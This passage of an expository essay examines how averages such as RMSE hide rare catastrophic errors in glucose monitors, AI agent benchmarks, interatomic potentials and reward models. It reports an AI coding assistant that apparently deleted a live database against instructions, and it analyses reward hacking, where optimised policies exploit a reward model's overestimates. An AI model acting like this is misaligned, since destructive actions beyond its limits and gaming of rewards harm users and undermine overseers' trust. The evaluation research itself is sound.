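The outright ban covers less than a patient might expect, because FDA sorts the cases by the monitor's reading, not the true level. If the blood level is 60 and the monitor reads 100, the reading falls in the middle band. It is 67% too high, so it counts among the fewer than 1% of readings in that band that are allowed to be more than 40% off. FDA therefore limits the rate of zone D's missed lows and bans only zone E's reversals. Sorting by reading does make sense, since a patient who sees 100 wants to know how far to trust it. A ban on errors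 in a study is also weaker than a ban on errors in use, because a monitor can pass if its rare gross error doesn't occur during the study.

### Pass-or-fail scores for language models and agents

Glucose errors vary in size, but most tests of language models and software agents record only whether the system succeeded. If an evaluator records 1 for a failure and 0 for a success, squaring changes nothing, because $1^2=1$ and $0^2=0$. The MSE and the MAE both equal the failure rate, and the RMSE is its square root. An agent that fails in 1% of tasks has an MSE of 0.01 and an RMSE of 0.1, no matter how much harm those failures do. Raising the errors to the fourth power, which clearly separated Models A and B, wouldn't help here, because every power of 1 is 1.

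*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) uses two imaginary agents to illustrate the problem. Both manage files with 80% accuracy. One occasionally misnames a folder or puts a file in the wrong place. The other permanently deletes documents from a shared drive twice, and once overwrites a configuration file that engineers need hours to rebuild. Both have an MSE of 0.2. Real agents have done worse. According to the paper, an AI assistant from the coding company Replit deleted a live database despite instructions not to.

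To measure such differences, Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 questions that require web browsing, file handling and several steps of reasoning. The other, τ-bench, simulates customer service at an airline, where the agent can change bookings and issue refunds. The researchers used only 26 of its 50 airline tasks, because another team had found mistakes in the other 24. They ran each task five times and calculated twelve metrics:

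- four for consistency, meaning whether repeated runs give the same outcome, take similar actions in a similar order, and use similar resources
- three for robustness to technical faults, changed data formats and reworded instructions
- three for predictability, meaning how well the agent's stated confidence matches its success
- two for safety.

The safety metrics start from a list of rules, such as checking a customer's identity before opening an account. A language model, GPT-4o, reads the record of each task and looks for violations. Compliance, $S_{\text{comp}}$, is the share of tasks with no violation. For each task that has one, the researchers take the most severe violation and give it a weight $w$ of 0.25 if its severity is low, 0.5 if it is medium and 1 if it is high. The harm score, $S_{\text{harm}}$, is 1 minus the average weight over those tasks, so a higher score means milder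 violations. The two combine into

$$R_{\text{Saf}}=1-(1-S_{\text{comp}})(1-S_{\text{harm}})=1-P(\text{violation})\times E[w\mid\text{violation}].$$

Suppose an agent breaks a rule in 30 of 1,000 tasks, 20 times with low severity, 6 with medium and 4 with high. The weights add up to 5 + 3 + 4 = 12, so their average over the 30 tasks is 0.4. Compliance is 0.97, the harm score is 0.6 and the safety score is $1-0.03\times0.4=0.988$.

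Because only the worst violation in each task counts, many minor violations can't outweigh a catastrophic one within that task. They can still add up across tasks. The product in the formula is the average weight over all 1,000 tasks, 12 divided by 1,000, so successes dilute a catastrophe exactly as they do in an MSE. An agent that does the worst possible harm in 1% of tasks scores 0.99, the same as an agent that commits a minor violation in 4% of them.

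Rabanser and colleagues call safety violations "a *tail phenomenon*" and write that an agent that causes catastrophic harm in 1% of cases shouldn't get a high safety score merely because the harm is rare. They therefore leave safety out of the overall reliability score, which averages consistency, predictability and robustness, and report the safety metrics separately as hard constraints. Princeton's *Methodology*, the project's technical documentation, adds that safety is about broken rules, not how reliably an agent does its tasks. Reporting safety separately prevents a good consistency score from hiding poor safety. But the safety score is still 0.99 for the agent they warn about, and they haven't set a limit that would turn the score into a constraint.

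The combined safety score can hide large differences in how severe agents' violations are. In the project's public results, on Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, two agents have the same compliance score, 0.96, and the same safety score, 0.98. Their harm scores are 0.71 and 0.45, so the second agent's average violation was nearly twice as severe as the first's. The second agent was also more accurate, completing 71.1% of tasks against 66.5%. Across all 15 agents, harm scores ranged from 0.39 to 0.88, while 14 of the safety scores lay between 0.90 and 1.00. It is therefore better to read the harm and compliance columns separately than to use the one that combines them.

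Newer models broke fewer rules. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation on τ-bench, and high-severity violations were rare for the strongest models. The newest models tested, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, already have stronger successors, whose violation rates may be lower still. However, 26 airline tasks are too few to estimate reliably how often any of these agents would do something disastrous. Rabanser and colleagues argue that an analysis of error severity would have revealed the danger in Replit's assistant before release. It could have done so only if the test had included a situation in which the agent could delete a database, and the agent had deleted it during the test.

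The weights are also questionable. The worst violation counts as much as four minor ones. Squaring the weights would raise that to 16, which is still far too few if the worst violation destroys a company's records and a minor one is a skipped formality. The conversion from the judge's scores also doesn't match the judge's instructions. GPT-4o rates each error from 0 to 10, and its instructions describe 6 to 8 as high severity, with the exposure of personal data as an example. But the researchers convert scores above 5.5 and up to 8 to medium, with a weight of 0.5. They acknowledge that using a language model as the judge raises reliability concerns and that their choice of metrics is partly subjective.

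### Failures that fall on one group

An average can also hide who bears the errors. A group with a high RMSE adds to the overall MSE in proportion to its share of the cases, just as an occasional failure does.

Suppose a glucose model has an RMSE of 20 mg/dL for 98% of patients and 60 for the other 2%. Its overall RMSE is 21.5, only 1.5 above the figure for the majority. That gap is smaller than the one between GluForecast and Gluformer, so a reader would think the model slightly mediocre. A larger test would estimate the overall RMSE more precisely, but that figure still wouldn't show that the model does much worse for 2% of patients.

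Machine-learning researchers call this hidden stratification when the test data do not identify the group. It has been a particular worry in medical imaging, where one diagnostic label can cover patients whose scans look different. An evaluator can't calculate the error for a group that nobody has recorded, so finding such a group usually means looking through individual failures for a common feature.

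Recent glucose studies found large differences between patients when researchers split the results, although the researchers knew in advance which groups to look for. *MetaboNet-Bench* found that every model was markedly less accurate for people under 20. In the study of young patients with automated pumps, the median patient had 0.18% of predictions in zone D, while the patient with the highest share had 1.81%. At 288 predictions a day, that is about one dangerous prediction every two days for the median patient and five a day for the patient with the highest share.

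*Uncertainty-aware fourier-encoded attentive Bi-GRU for non-invasive blood glucose estimation* describes another example, a model that estimates glucose from optical and electrical signals at the skin. It placed 99.1% of its test predictions in zones A and B. The remaining 0.9% were all in zone D, and they occurred at the very low and very high glucose levels for which the researchers had little data. If such levels made up 5% of the test set, the model would have failed on 18% of them. The researchers split their data by sample, not by person, and had not yet applied the grid to predictions for people whose data was not used in training.

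Some groups are missing from the test altogether. *MetaboNet-Bench* leaves out patients who inject insulin several times a day instead of using a pump, because their long-acting insulin lasts longer than the 15 hours of history that the models receive. This is a sound reason to exclude them, but a good score on the benchmark doesn't show how well a model would work for them.

Whether concentrated failures are worse than scattered ones depends on whether anyone knows about them. Suppose two agents each complete 60% of tasks, but one always succeeds at the same 60% while the other has a 60% chance at every task. Rabanser and colleagues distinguish them with a metric called outcome consistency, which is the average of $(2p-1)^2$ over tasks, where $p$ is the agent's success rate on a task. The predictable agent scores 1, and the erratic one, with enough runs, scores $(2\times0.6-1)^2=0.04$. Rabanser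 and colleagues prefer the predictable agent because its developers can fix the failures or keep the agent away from those tasks.

This is right for tasks that a company can identify and withhold, but it is less reassuring for a patient who belongs to the failing 2% and hasn't been told. A patient who gets an occasional bad forecast can often correct for it using the next one, five minutes later, but that doesn't work if every forecast is bad. FDA's criteria for monitors address this partly by requiring labels to describe accuracy separately for five ranges of blood glucose, starting with levels below 54, and for each part of the body where users may wear the sensor. Manufacturers must also show that the monitor performs similarly in children, or justify why they don't need to.

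### The objection that severity is subjective

RMSE has an advantage over all of these alternatives. Two teams with the same predictions and true values will calculate the same RMSE, but they may disagree about how severe the errors are. *The Diabits App for Smartphone-Assisted Predictive Monitoring of Glycemia* used two established grids, Clarke's and the later Parkes grid, to sort 6.9 million glucose predictions that an app had made for its 500 most active users in 2019. For predictions 15 minutes ahead, the grids nearly agreed about the accurate cases, placing 95.6% and 96.3% in zone A, but the Clarke grid put 20,011 predictions in zones D and E, while the Parkes grid put 74 there.

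Depending on the grid, one in 343 of the app's predictions is dangerous, or one in about 93,000. A company that could choose its grid after seeing the results could make its product look 270 times safer. The severity of an agent's mistakes is even harder to grade, because there is no common unit for comparing a refund to the wrong customer with a leaked address.

An unweighted average is also a severity scale. Reporting a failure rate gives every failure a weight of 1, which treats a deleted database as exactly as bad as a formatting slip. Reporting RMSE treats predicting 290 when the true glucose level is 350 as more than twice as bad as predicting 100 when it is 60. Few people would defend either judgment if asked directly. RMSE gives teams an agreed calculation, but a severity scale would too if they fixed it before the test.

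The objection still has merit when a scale combines different harms into one number. If one agent commits ten low-severity violations in 1,000 tasks and another commits two high-severity ones, Rabanser and colleagues' weights give totals of 2.5 and 2, so the second agent looks safer. It looks safer still if every violation counts the same. But if one high-severity violation counts for more than five low-severity ones, the first agent looks safer. The test results can't show which weights are right, so evaluators should publish the number of failures at each severity level and let readers apply their own weights.

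The choice of weights often doesn't matter. If one system has no more failures than another at or above each level of severity, it does at least as well under any scale that gives worse failures more weight. In *MetaboNet-Bench*, GluForecast had the largest share of predictions in zone A, and no other model had a smaller share in zones C to E, so no weighting of zone B against those three together could put another model ahead of it. FDA's ban on reversed readings also avoids weighing errors against each other, because no number of accurate readings can make up for a reversed one, but someone still had to set the limits at 70 and 180.

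Measures that focus on the worst cases, such as expected shortfall, have the same problem. They depend on a scale to determine which cases are worst, and when an agent is scored only 0 or 1, all its failures tie.

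## When using a system leads it to its worst errors

A test's RMSE predicts the RMSE in use only if the mix of cases stays the same. In testing, Model A fails on one case in 10,000, with an error of 50, and has an RMSE of 1.118. If such cases made up 1% of its use, the same model would have an RMSE of about 5.1.

The mix of inputs can change for outside reasons, for example when a hospital starts treating older patients than those in the test. A system's own outputs can also change the mix, and then one error can make others more likely. This happens when each prediction determines the next input, as in a simulation. It also happens when people use the predictions to search for the best option, because the search favours options that the system overrates.

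### Simulations of atoms

A machine-learned interatomic potential is a model that predicts the total energy of a set of atoms from their positions and elements. It generally also gives the force on each atom, which is the slope of the energy as the atom moves (Jacobs, Morgan and colleagues, 2025, *A practical guide to machine learning interatomic potentials*). Developers usually train these models on density functional theory (DFT) calculations, a quantum-mechanical method that is too slow for large or long simulations. A potential's error is usually its difference from DFT, not from experiment.

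In a molecular dynamics simulation, the potential predicts the forces on the atoms, the program uses those forces to move each atom a tiny distance, and the new positions become the next input. A typical step covers 0.25 femtoseconds, so a simulation of 20 picoseconds (20 trillionths of a second) takes 80,000 steps. With 200 atoms, that makes 16 million force predictions. If one in a million were badly wrong, the run would contain about 16 bad forces.

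That estimate is too optimistic because it assumes that one badly predicted force does not affect the next prediction. A large force error can push an atom into a place it would never reach in reality. The training data probably contain nothing like the new arrangement, so the next prediction is likely to be worse. By contrast, a wrong weather forecast doesn't change the weather. *Risk-Controlled DFT Selection for Machine-Learned Interatomic Potentials* (Ryu, Jung and colleagues, 2026) estimates the maximum force error separately from the average because a single badly predicted atom can crash a simulation.

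*FP-DeErr* (Amirian, Saravanan and colleagues, 2026) measured how common large force errors are in eleven general-purpose potentials, using MatPES, a DFT dataset with many atoms far from equilibrium. Five of the potentials illustrate how poorly RMSE indicates the rate of large errors. The figures are errors in the strength of the force, in electronvolts per ångström (eV/Å).

| Potential | MAE | RMSE | Share of errors above 1 eV/Å |
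|---|---|---|---|
| M3GNet | 0.44 | 1.49 | 10.79% |
| GRACE | 0.16 | 1.49 | 2.08% |
| Orb | 0.17 | 1.12 | 2.00% |
| MACE-MatPES | 0.08 | 1.10 | 0.25% |
| UMA | 0.56 | 7.93 | 2.69% |

M3GNet and GRACE have the same RMSE, but M3GNet makes five times as many errors above 1 eV/Å. Orb makes eight times as many such errors as MACE-MatPES with nearly the same RMSE, though MACE-MatPES had the advantage of being trained on this dataset. UMA's RMSE, by contrast, is high enough to be a warning. It comes from a small share of the atoms, with errors above 5 eV/Å on 0.65% of all those tested. Without its errors above 1 eV/Å, UMA's RMSE would be 0.21 eV/Å, among the lowest of the eleven potentials. Every potential made some errors above 10 eV/Å.

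The choice of test atoms matters as much as the choice of potential. Amirian and colleagues count an atom as far from equilibrium if the true force on it exceeds 1 eV/Å, as can happen when an ion migrates or a hot crystal vibrates strongly. Such atoms make up 26.8% of the MatPES atoms they evaluated but only 6.1% of MPTrj, a dataset that mostly covers atoms settling into stable positions. M3GNet's RMSE is 2.76 on the far-from-equilibrium atoms and 1.49 overall, which implies about 0.49 on the rest. If its errors within each group stayed the same, its RMSE on a test set with MPTrj's mix of the two groups would be about 0.83. A simulation in which most atoms are far from equilibrium could therefore have about three times that RMSE.

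Some of the most important moments in a simulation are very rare. Atoms in a solid spend nearly all their time vibrating around fixed sites and only occasionally hop to a neighbouring site. Those hops determine how fast ions move through a battery material, but a test on randomly chosen moments might not include any. Amirian and colleagues cite earlier work in which potentials with low average errors still performed poorly on rare events such as diffusion.

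### Ordinary average errors, wrong events

Kang, Purcell and colleagues (2024), in *Accelerating the Training and Improving the Reliability of Machine-Learned Interatomic Potentials*, trained potentials for 112 materials and tested them on held-out DFT data. For every material, the mean absolute error was below 1 meV per atom for energy and below 0.01 eV/Å for forces. But the potentials for ten of the materials made serious errors outside the range of their training data, and their average errors did not distinguish them from the other 102.

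In copper iodide, a defect sometimes forms spontaneously and sharply reduces how well the material conducts heat. The defect took more than 35 picoseconds to appear in one DFT simulation. Kang and colleagues trained the potential on a run without the defect, to imitate researchers who did not know about it. The potential then failed to reproduce the defect in 30 simulations of 1,000 picoseconds each.

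The potential for silver gallium selenide had the opposite fault, predicting a stable defect state that does not exist according to DFT. The defect formed 480 picoseconds into a simulation, so anyone who had stopped it at 400 picoseconds would have seen nothing wrong.

To repair the potentials, Kang and colleagues trained six versions of each on different samples of data and used them to explore new arrangements of atoms. Where the six versions' predictions differed widely, the researchers ran DFT and added the result to the training data. After five rounds, the copper iodide potential reproduced the real defect. The same method removed the false defect from silver gallium selenide, but the average energy error rose because the newly explored region had too few data points for a good fit. Potentials trained on 300 randomly chosen snapshots had excellent test errors but still produced false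 events, so anyone choosing between the potentials by average error would have picked a faulty one.

These averages were MAEs. An RMSE would have given more weight to large errors, but only to those on arrangements that the test contained.

### How well force RMSE predicts simulation errors

RMSE did better in a large comparison. Gawkowski, Artrith and colleagues (2026), in *Dyna-Mat*, ran simulations with 15 potentials and compared them with 17 DFT simulations, one per material. Potentials with a lower force RMSE tended strongly to have lower errors in atomic spacing and vibrations. Between the oldest and newest of four groups of potentials, the median force RMSE fell from 0.166 to 0.054 eV/Å, and the median vibration error from about 25% to about 17%. Part of the correlation may arise because newer potentials are better at everything, but someone who used force RMSE to choose among the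 potentials would usually have chosen well.

Pressure was an exception. Its errors had little relation to force RMSE or to any other measure in the comparison, perhaps because the DFT calculations behind the training data were not precise enough for pressure.

Some potentials also failed on individual materials. UMA-M-P1, one of the newest, had a spacing error of 21.5% for a platinum-cobalt alloy, while the worst potential in the oldest group had an error of 12.2%. The researchers had fixed the crystal's size at its experimental value, which was far from equilibrium for UMA. When they let a smaller UMA model adjust the size first, the pressure became reasonable, so a user who knew about the problem could have avoided it.

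The findings of Kang and Gawkowski are compatible. Gawkowski and colleagues measured force errors on snapshots from DFT simulations of the same materials at the same temperatures, so their test cases closely resembled the cases that arise in use. Their simulations also lasted only about 20 picoseconds, which is too short for the defects in copper iodide and silver gallium selenide to appear. Their results provide good evidence that RMSE on suitable cases predicts ordinary behaviour, but almost none about rare events.

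In *A strategic roadmap for an atomistic machine-learning ecosystem*, fifty researchers (Behler, Ceriotti and colleagues, 2026) similarly call test-set RMSE "necessary but rarely sufficient". They add that a potential with a mediocre RMSE can be good enough if its errors cancel in the quantity of interest. They want developers to always report the distribution of errors, and to check both stability in long simulations and results such as melting temperatures.

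### Testing a simulation in use

The natural way to catch errors that build up is to run the system as people will use it and check the results. This requires a reference long enough to contain the rare events. *Looking Under the Streetlight* (Olsson, Noé and colleagues, 2026) discusses AI models that generate molecular states without simulating every step. Researchers often compare these models with short simulations, which can make a correct model look wrong. In one case, a model trained on runs of about a nanosecond predicted states that appeared in neither the training data nor the test data. Much longer simulations confirmed that these states, which evaluators would normally call hallucinations, were real.

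A long DFT reference often takes too much computing time, which is why people use interatomic potentials. Users can instead monitor a simulation and run DFT only on suspicious arrangements, as Kang and colleagues did when their six potentials gave different predictions. But potentials with similar training can all make the same mistake, which a check for disagreement would miss.

Ryu and colleagues train a separate model to predict how large a potential's error will be, instead of relying on disagreement. They use DFT for arrangements whose predicted error is above a cutoff. They calculate this cutoff from molecules with known errors, so that the expected remaining error stays below a limit the user sets. This guarantee holds no matter how poor the error predictor is, but a poor one sends nearly everything to DFT.

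The guarantee has two gaps when it comes to rare disasters. Ryu and colleagues cap the errors, so an enormous error counts no more than one at the cap. They also assume that the molecules in use are exchangeable with those used to set the cutoff, which roughly means that both come at random from the same mix. That assumption is reasonable for screening a fixed list of molecules, but much less so for a simulation that may drift into arrangements unlike any in the calibration data.

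### Optimising a learned reward

Nobody can write down a formula for how good an answer to any question is, so developers of language models often use reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of answers, and developers use these comparisons to fit a reward model that predicts a score for any answer. They then train the language model, which they call the policy, to produce answers with high predicted scores. The reward model's error on an answer is the predicted score minus the answer's true quality.

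An answer can have a high predicted score because it is good or because the reward model overrates it, so picking the answer with the highest score selects for overestimates as well as for quality. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) makes the same point about reward models that are accurate on average, and treats when optimisation remains safe as an open problem.

Suppose a reward model has the errors of Model A. It scores 10,000 equally likely answers with true qualities between 0 and 10. The predicted score is off by 1 for every answer except a worthless one, which has a true quality of 0 and a predicted score of 50. The RMSE is 1.118. A common method called best-of-N generates N answers and returns the one with the highest predicted score, so it returns the worthless answer whenever that answer is among the N.

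| Answers generated | Chance of returning the worthless one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% |
| 100 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 9.5% |
| 10,000 | 63% |
| Every possible answer | 100% |

Model B's errors are all of size 1.15, so even a search of every possible answer would lose at most 2.3 points of quality, because the chosen answer might be overrated by 1.15 and the best answer underrated by 1.15. Model A still has the lower RMSE, although enough optimisation makes it useless.

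The direction of the error also matters. If the reward model had given the worthless answer a score of −50, the RMSE would be the same and the mistake would do no harm. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) sorts reward errors by their effect on training. The best-known harmful error is predicting a higher reward for a bad answer than for the best one. Predicting a moderate reward for a bad answer can also do harm, because training may stall near that answer.

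Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, observed overoptimisation on school-level mathematics problems. As N rose, accuracy improved and then fell, while the answers' predicted rewards stayed high.

### How far optimisation can magnify the RMSE

The damage depends on how far the policy moves from the model that generated the test answers. Let $p(y)$ be the probability that the original model gives answer $y$, let $q(y)$ be the probability under the optimised policy, and let $e(y)$ be the reward model's error. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a standard result about averages of products, gives

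$$E_q|e|=E_p\!\left[\frac{q}{p}\,|e|\right]\le\sqrt{C}\times\text{RMSE},\qquad C=E_p\!\left[\left(\frac{q}{p}\right)^2\right],$$

where the RMSE is for answers from the original model. If the policy hasn't changed, $C$ is 1. If it always gives an answer that the original model gave once in 10,000 times, $C$ is 10,000 and the expected error can be up to 100 times the RMSE. In the example this limit is 111.8.

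For best-of-N, $C$ is at most N. The expected error from choosing the best of four answers is therefore at most twice the RMSE, so mild selection is fairly safe if the reward model is accurate.

Huang and colleagues proved that stronger optimisation has no comparable safety in general. Take any method of choosing answers and any value of $C$ from 16 up to the largest that a policy can reach. Then there is a true reward, and a reward model with the given RMSE, for which the method does worse than some policy within that value of $C$ by at least

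$$\tfrac14\sqrt{C}\times\text{RMSE}.$$

If rewards run from 0 to 1, the RMSE is 0.01, and $C$ is 10,000, then the shortfall is at least 0.25, or 25 times the RMSE. This is a worst case, so it doesn't show that a typical reward model will do so badly. But it applies to every method, including cautious ones, so a low RMSE cannot by itself guarantee a good result after optimisation.

### Heavy-tailed errors and the KL penalty

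Developers usually try to prevent overoptimisation by penalising the policy for moving away from the original model. The standard penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of $\log(q/p)$ over the new policy's answers, where $q$ and $p$ are the probabilities of an answer under the new policy and the original model. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proved that the penalty's effect depends on the tail of the errors in the predicted reward. The paper writes the predicted reward as $U=V+X$, where $V$ is the true quality and $X$ is the error. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding $x$ eventually falls more slowly than $e^{-tx}$ for every positive $t$.

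If the predicted reward is heavy-tailed under the original model and has a finite mean, a policy can have an arbitrarily high average predicted reward while its KL divergence from the original model is arbitrarily close to zero. If the true quality is light-tailed, so that the heavy tail comes from errors in the predicted reward, the average quality of such policies approaches a value no higher than the original model's. Kwa and colleagues call this "catastrophic Goodhart", after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target.

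Comparing two error distributions shows why. In one, the probability of an overestimate larger than $t$ is $1/t^3$ (for $t$ above 1), and in the other it is $e^{-t}$. Their RMSEs are similar, at 1.73 and 1.41. Suppose a policy produces extreme overestimates slightly more often, just enough to raise the average predicted reward by at least 10.

| Size of overestimates | New probability | KL divergence with tail $1/t^3$ | KL divergence with tail $e^{-t}$ |
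|---|---|---|---|
| Above 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| Above 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 10.0 |

With the heavy tail, the penalty nearly vanishes as the overestimates become rarer and more extreme. With the light tail, it stays near 10.

The theorem shows that these policies exist but not that training will find them, and Kwa and colleagues think training will more likely lead to other policies. They also proved a reassuring result for light-tailed errors. If these errors are independent of true quality, quality has no upper limit, and the predicted reward has a continuous distribution, the optimal policy's quality grows without limit as the KL penalty weakens.

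The independence assumption probably fails in practice. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which the reward model is exact for very good and very bad answers but noisy for mediocre ones. The errors are light-tailed and average zero at every level of quality. Even so, nearly all the answers with extremely high scores are mediocre ones with large positive errors.

The reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested mostly appeared light-tailed. They scored 30,000 random strings with each of two models, and 16,000 answers from a language model with one of them. They also searched for strings with unusually high scores. A policy that used the highest-scoring string 1% of the time would have gained less than 0.03 in average reward, at a KL divergence of 13.35. This is good evidence against an easily found catastrophe in those models, but the search covered a tiny part of the possible strings,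 and both models are small by current standards.

### Limiting the error or the reach

Model B is safe to optimise because its error is bounded everywhere. If a reward model is never wrong by more than $\delta$ on any answer the policy can produce, the answer with the highest predicted score is at most $2\delta$ worse than the best one. An average over test answers cannot establish such a bound. Testing the optimised policy can reveal overestimates that it already exploits, but if developers correct those and train again, the retrained policy may exploit others.

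The alternative is to limit how far the policy can move. The quantity $C-1$ is the chi-squared divergence, so when it is limited, a low RMSE also limits the expected error in use. Chi-squared divergence is sensitive to extreme cases that KL divergence misses. In the heavy-tailed example, the KL divergence falls from 0.15 to 0.0003, while the chi-squared divergence rises from about 100,000 to about 100 million. Huang and colleagues built a chi-squared penalty into a replacement for best-of-N and proved that the replacement's performance doesn't degrade as N grows.

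*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) applies the same penalty to systems that act over many steps. It starts with a proxy reward that correlates with the true reward on the situations and actions of a base policy. If both rewards are rescaled to mean 0 and standard deviation 1, a correlation of $r$ means an MSE of $2(1-r)$, so a high correlation is the same kind of evidence as a low RMSE. In simulations of traffic, a pandemic and blood glucose control, and in training a language model, optimising the proxy broke the correlation and pushed the true reward below the base policy's. A chi-squared penalty on differences between how often the system and the base policy encounter each situation and take each action prevented this.

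The strength of the penalty depends on the correlation $r$. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) gives it as $\sigma\sqrt{1-r^2}$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the proxy reward. At a correlation of 0.9, the penalty is still 44% as strong as it would be for an almost uncorrelated proxy.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) followed up the work of Kwa and colleagues in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, using a family of penalties called Rényi divergences, one of which is the logarithm of $C$. They proved that limiting any Rényi divergence of order above 1 also limits how much predicted reward can rise, even for some heavy-tailed rewards. Their theorem doesn't cover tails as heavy as $1/t^3$, and a limit on predicted reward doesn't guarantee true quality. Because ordinary reward models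 seemed light-tailed, they made the rewards in their experiments heavy-tailed by raising scores to powers of up to 10. With a KL penalty, higher predicted rewards did not reliably bring higher scores from a stronger reward model. The relationship was steadier with the higher-order penalties.

Developers can also cap the rewards, which removes the heavy tail. Kwa and colleagues warn that this can backfire when the true stakes are extreme. A trading agent with capped rewards is penalized no more for a ruinous loss than for a large one.

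All these penalties may make a policy miss much better answers, because they keep it close to the original model. People can search more freely when they can check the results. Chemists who use an interatomic potential to look for stable structures are also optimising, and may find structures whose stability the potential overestimates. But they can run DFT on the few best candidates, and Behler and colleagues report that combining the two methods can reduce the computation needed for a search by up to 90%. The final check on a language model's answers is usually human judgment, which is slow and can be wrong.

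## Measures that describe the worst cases

RMSE limits the number of large errors only loosely, and Model A, with one error of 50, has a lower RMSE than Model B, whose errors are all 1.15. An evaluator worried about catastrophic failures can instead calculate a measure from the worst cases themselves. There are five main measures of this kind, each suited to a different question.

### Five measures

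The exceedance rate is the share of cases whose error or harm passes a stated threshold. For a threshold $t$ and errors $e_1,\dots,e_n$,

$$\text{exceedance rate}=\frac{\text{number of cases with }|e_i|>t}{n}.$$

The rate of errors above a threshold measures how often something unacceptable happens. With a threshold of 10, the rate is 1 in 10,000 for Model A and zero for Model B. The rate doesn't depend on how far an error exceeds the threshold, so an error of 11 counts the same as one of 11,000. A badly chosen threshold can also mislead. With a threshold of 1.1, Model A's rate is still 1 in 10,000, but Model B's is 100%.

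*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) estimates exceedance rates for severe consumption of computing resources in ten open-weight language models and two frontier models. The method collects prompts in stages, with each stage requiring more extreme behaviour, and multiplies the probabilities of getting from each stage to the next. If one prompt in ten reaches the first stage, one in ten of those reaches the second, and so on, the rate after four stages is 1 in 10,000. The result applies to a stated mix of prompts, so people who use a model differently may see a different rate.

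A quantile reverses the question. The evaluator fixes a share of the cases, $\beta$, and finds the smallest value that at least this share of the errors does not exceed:

$$Q_\beta=\min\{x:\ |e_i|\le x\text{ in at least }\beta n\text{ cases}\}.$$

People in finance call this quantile "value at risk". The 99% quantile is 1 for A and 1.15 for B, and A's would be the same without its disaster. Even A's 99.99% quantile is 1, because 9,999 of its 10,000 errors are no larger than 1.

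Value at risk is the smallest loss in the worst 5% of cases, but people often misdescribe it as the largest, as Acerbi, Nordio and Sirtori point out in *Expected Shortfall as a Tool for Financial Risk Management*. They compare two portfolios that both have a value at risk of 100 euros. In one, every loss in the worst 5% of cases is 100 euros, while in the other those losses start at 100 euros and have no upper limit.

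Expected shortfall, also called conditional value at risk or CVaR, is the average error within the worst stated share of cases. Acerbi and Tasche (2001), in *Expected Shortfall*, present it as the answer to a more natural question, namely how much one should expect to lose in those cases. Sort the errors by size so that $|e|_{(1)}$ is the largest, and let $k=qn$ be the number of cases in the worst share $q$. Then

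$$\text{ES}_q=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}|e|_{(i)}.$$

The worst 1% of Model A's cases are one error of 50 and 99 errors of 1, so the expected shortfall is 149 divided by 100, or 1.49. The measure depends on both the size and the number of the large errors but doesn't separate them, so a hundred errors of 1.49 would give the same figure.

The maximum error, $\max_i|e_i|$, is the largest single error in the test. It is 50 for A and 1.15 for B. It does not show how often such errors occur, and adding cases to a test can never lower it, so comparing the maximum from a million cases with one from a thousand is unfair. It is also the limiting case of expected shortfall, which equals the MAE over all cases and the maximum error over the single worst case. Anderson, Xu and Zhang (2014) analyse how close expected shortfall and the maximum error are, and how far decisions based on them differ, when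 expected shortfall covers a very small share of cases.

To calculate a severity-weighted cost, the evaluator assigns a cost $c_i$ to what happens in each case and takes the average:

$$\text{severity-weighted cost}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}c_i.$$

One measure estimates the average harm that a system's mistakes cause per use. Harm doesn't have to rise with the numerical size of the error, so missing a low blood glucose level can be more harmful than making a larger error at a high level. The other measures can also use harm in place of error size. Suppose the harm from an ordinary error equals its size, and the harm from an error of 50 is 10,000. The average harm is then 2.00 for A and 1.15 for B.

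A severity-weighted measure has a weakness because somebody has to choose the weights. Any finite weight also implies that enough good results make up for a disaster, which is hard to reconcile with calling it catastrophic. An evaluator who means the word literally needs a limit on the exceedance rate, similar to the FDA's ban on reversed readings in studies of glucose monitors.

| Measure | Model A | Model B | Lower for |
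|---|---|---|---|
| 99% quantile | 1 | 1.15 | A |
| Expected shortfall, worst 5% | 1.10 | 1.15 | A |
| Expected shortfall, worst 1% | 1.49 | 1.15 | B |
| Expected shortfall, worst 0.1% | 5.9 | 1.15 | B |
| Maximum error | 50 | 1.15 | B |
| Exceedance rate above 10 | 1 in 10,000 | 0 | B |
| Severity-weighted cost, disaster = 10,000 | 2.00 | 1.15 | B |

### Failures rarer than the chosen level

Model A still ranks better on expected shortfall over the worst 5%, because that group contains 499 ordinary errors along with the catastrophic failure. The ranking reverses when the group shrinks to 326 cases, about 3.3% of the test.

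Suppose that failures of size $M$ occur at a rate $p$, that all other errors have the smaller size $r$, and that $p$ is less than the share $q$. In the long run,

$$\text{ES}_q=r+\frac{p}{q}(M-r).$$

The MAE has the same form with $p$ in place of $p/q$. Taking the worst 1% therefore makes a rare failure's contribution 100 times larger than in the MAE, but the contribution still shrinks in proportion to $p$. The quantile is worse in this respect, because if failures are rarer than 1 in 100, the 99% quantile is $r$ no matter how large $M$ is.

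A tail measure can therefore hide failures that are rarer than the level it uses. This matters for any system with very many users. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) warns that even rare worst-case behaviours will occur when people query models billions of times a day. Suppose a model answers a billion queries a day and fails disastrously on one in ten million, or 100 a day. Even the worst 0.1% of its answers amounts to a million answers, of which 999,900 are ordinary. With Model A's error sizes, the expected shortfall is 1.005, so the model looks safer than Model B.

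It is better to set $q$ no higher than the rate of disasters that users could tolerate, but a smaller $q$ covers fewer test cases, which makes the estimate less certain.

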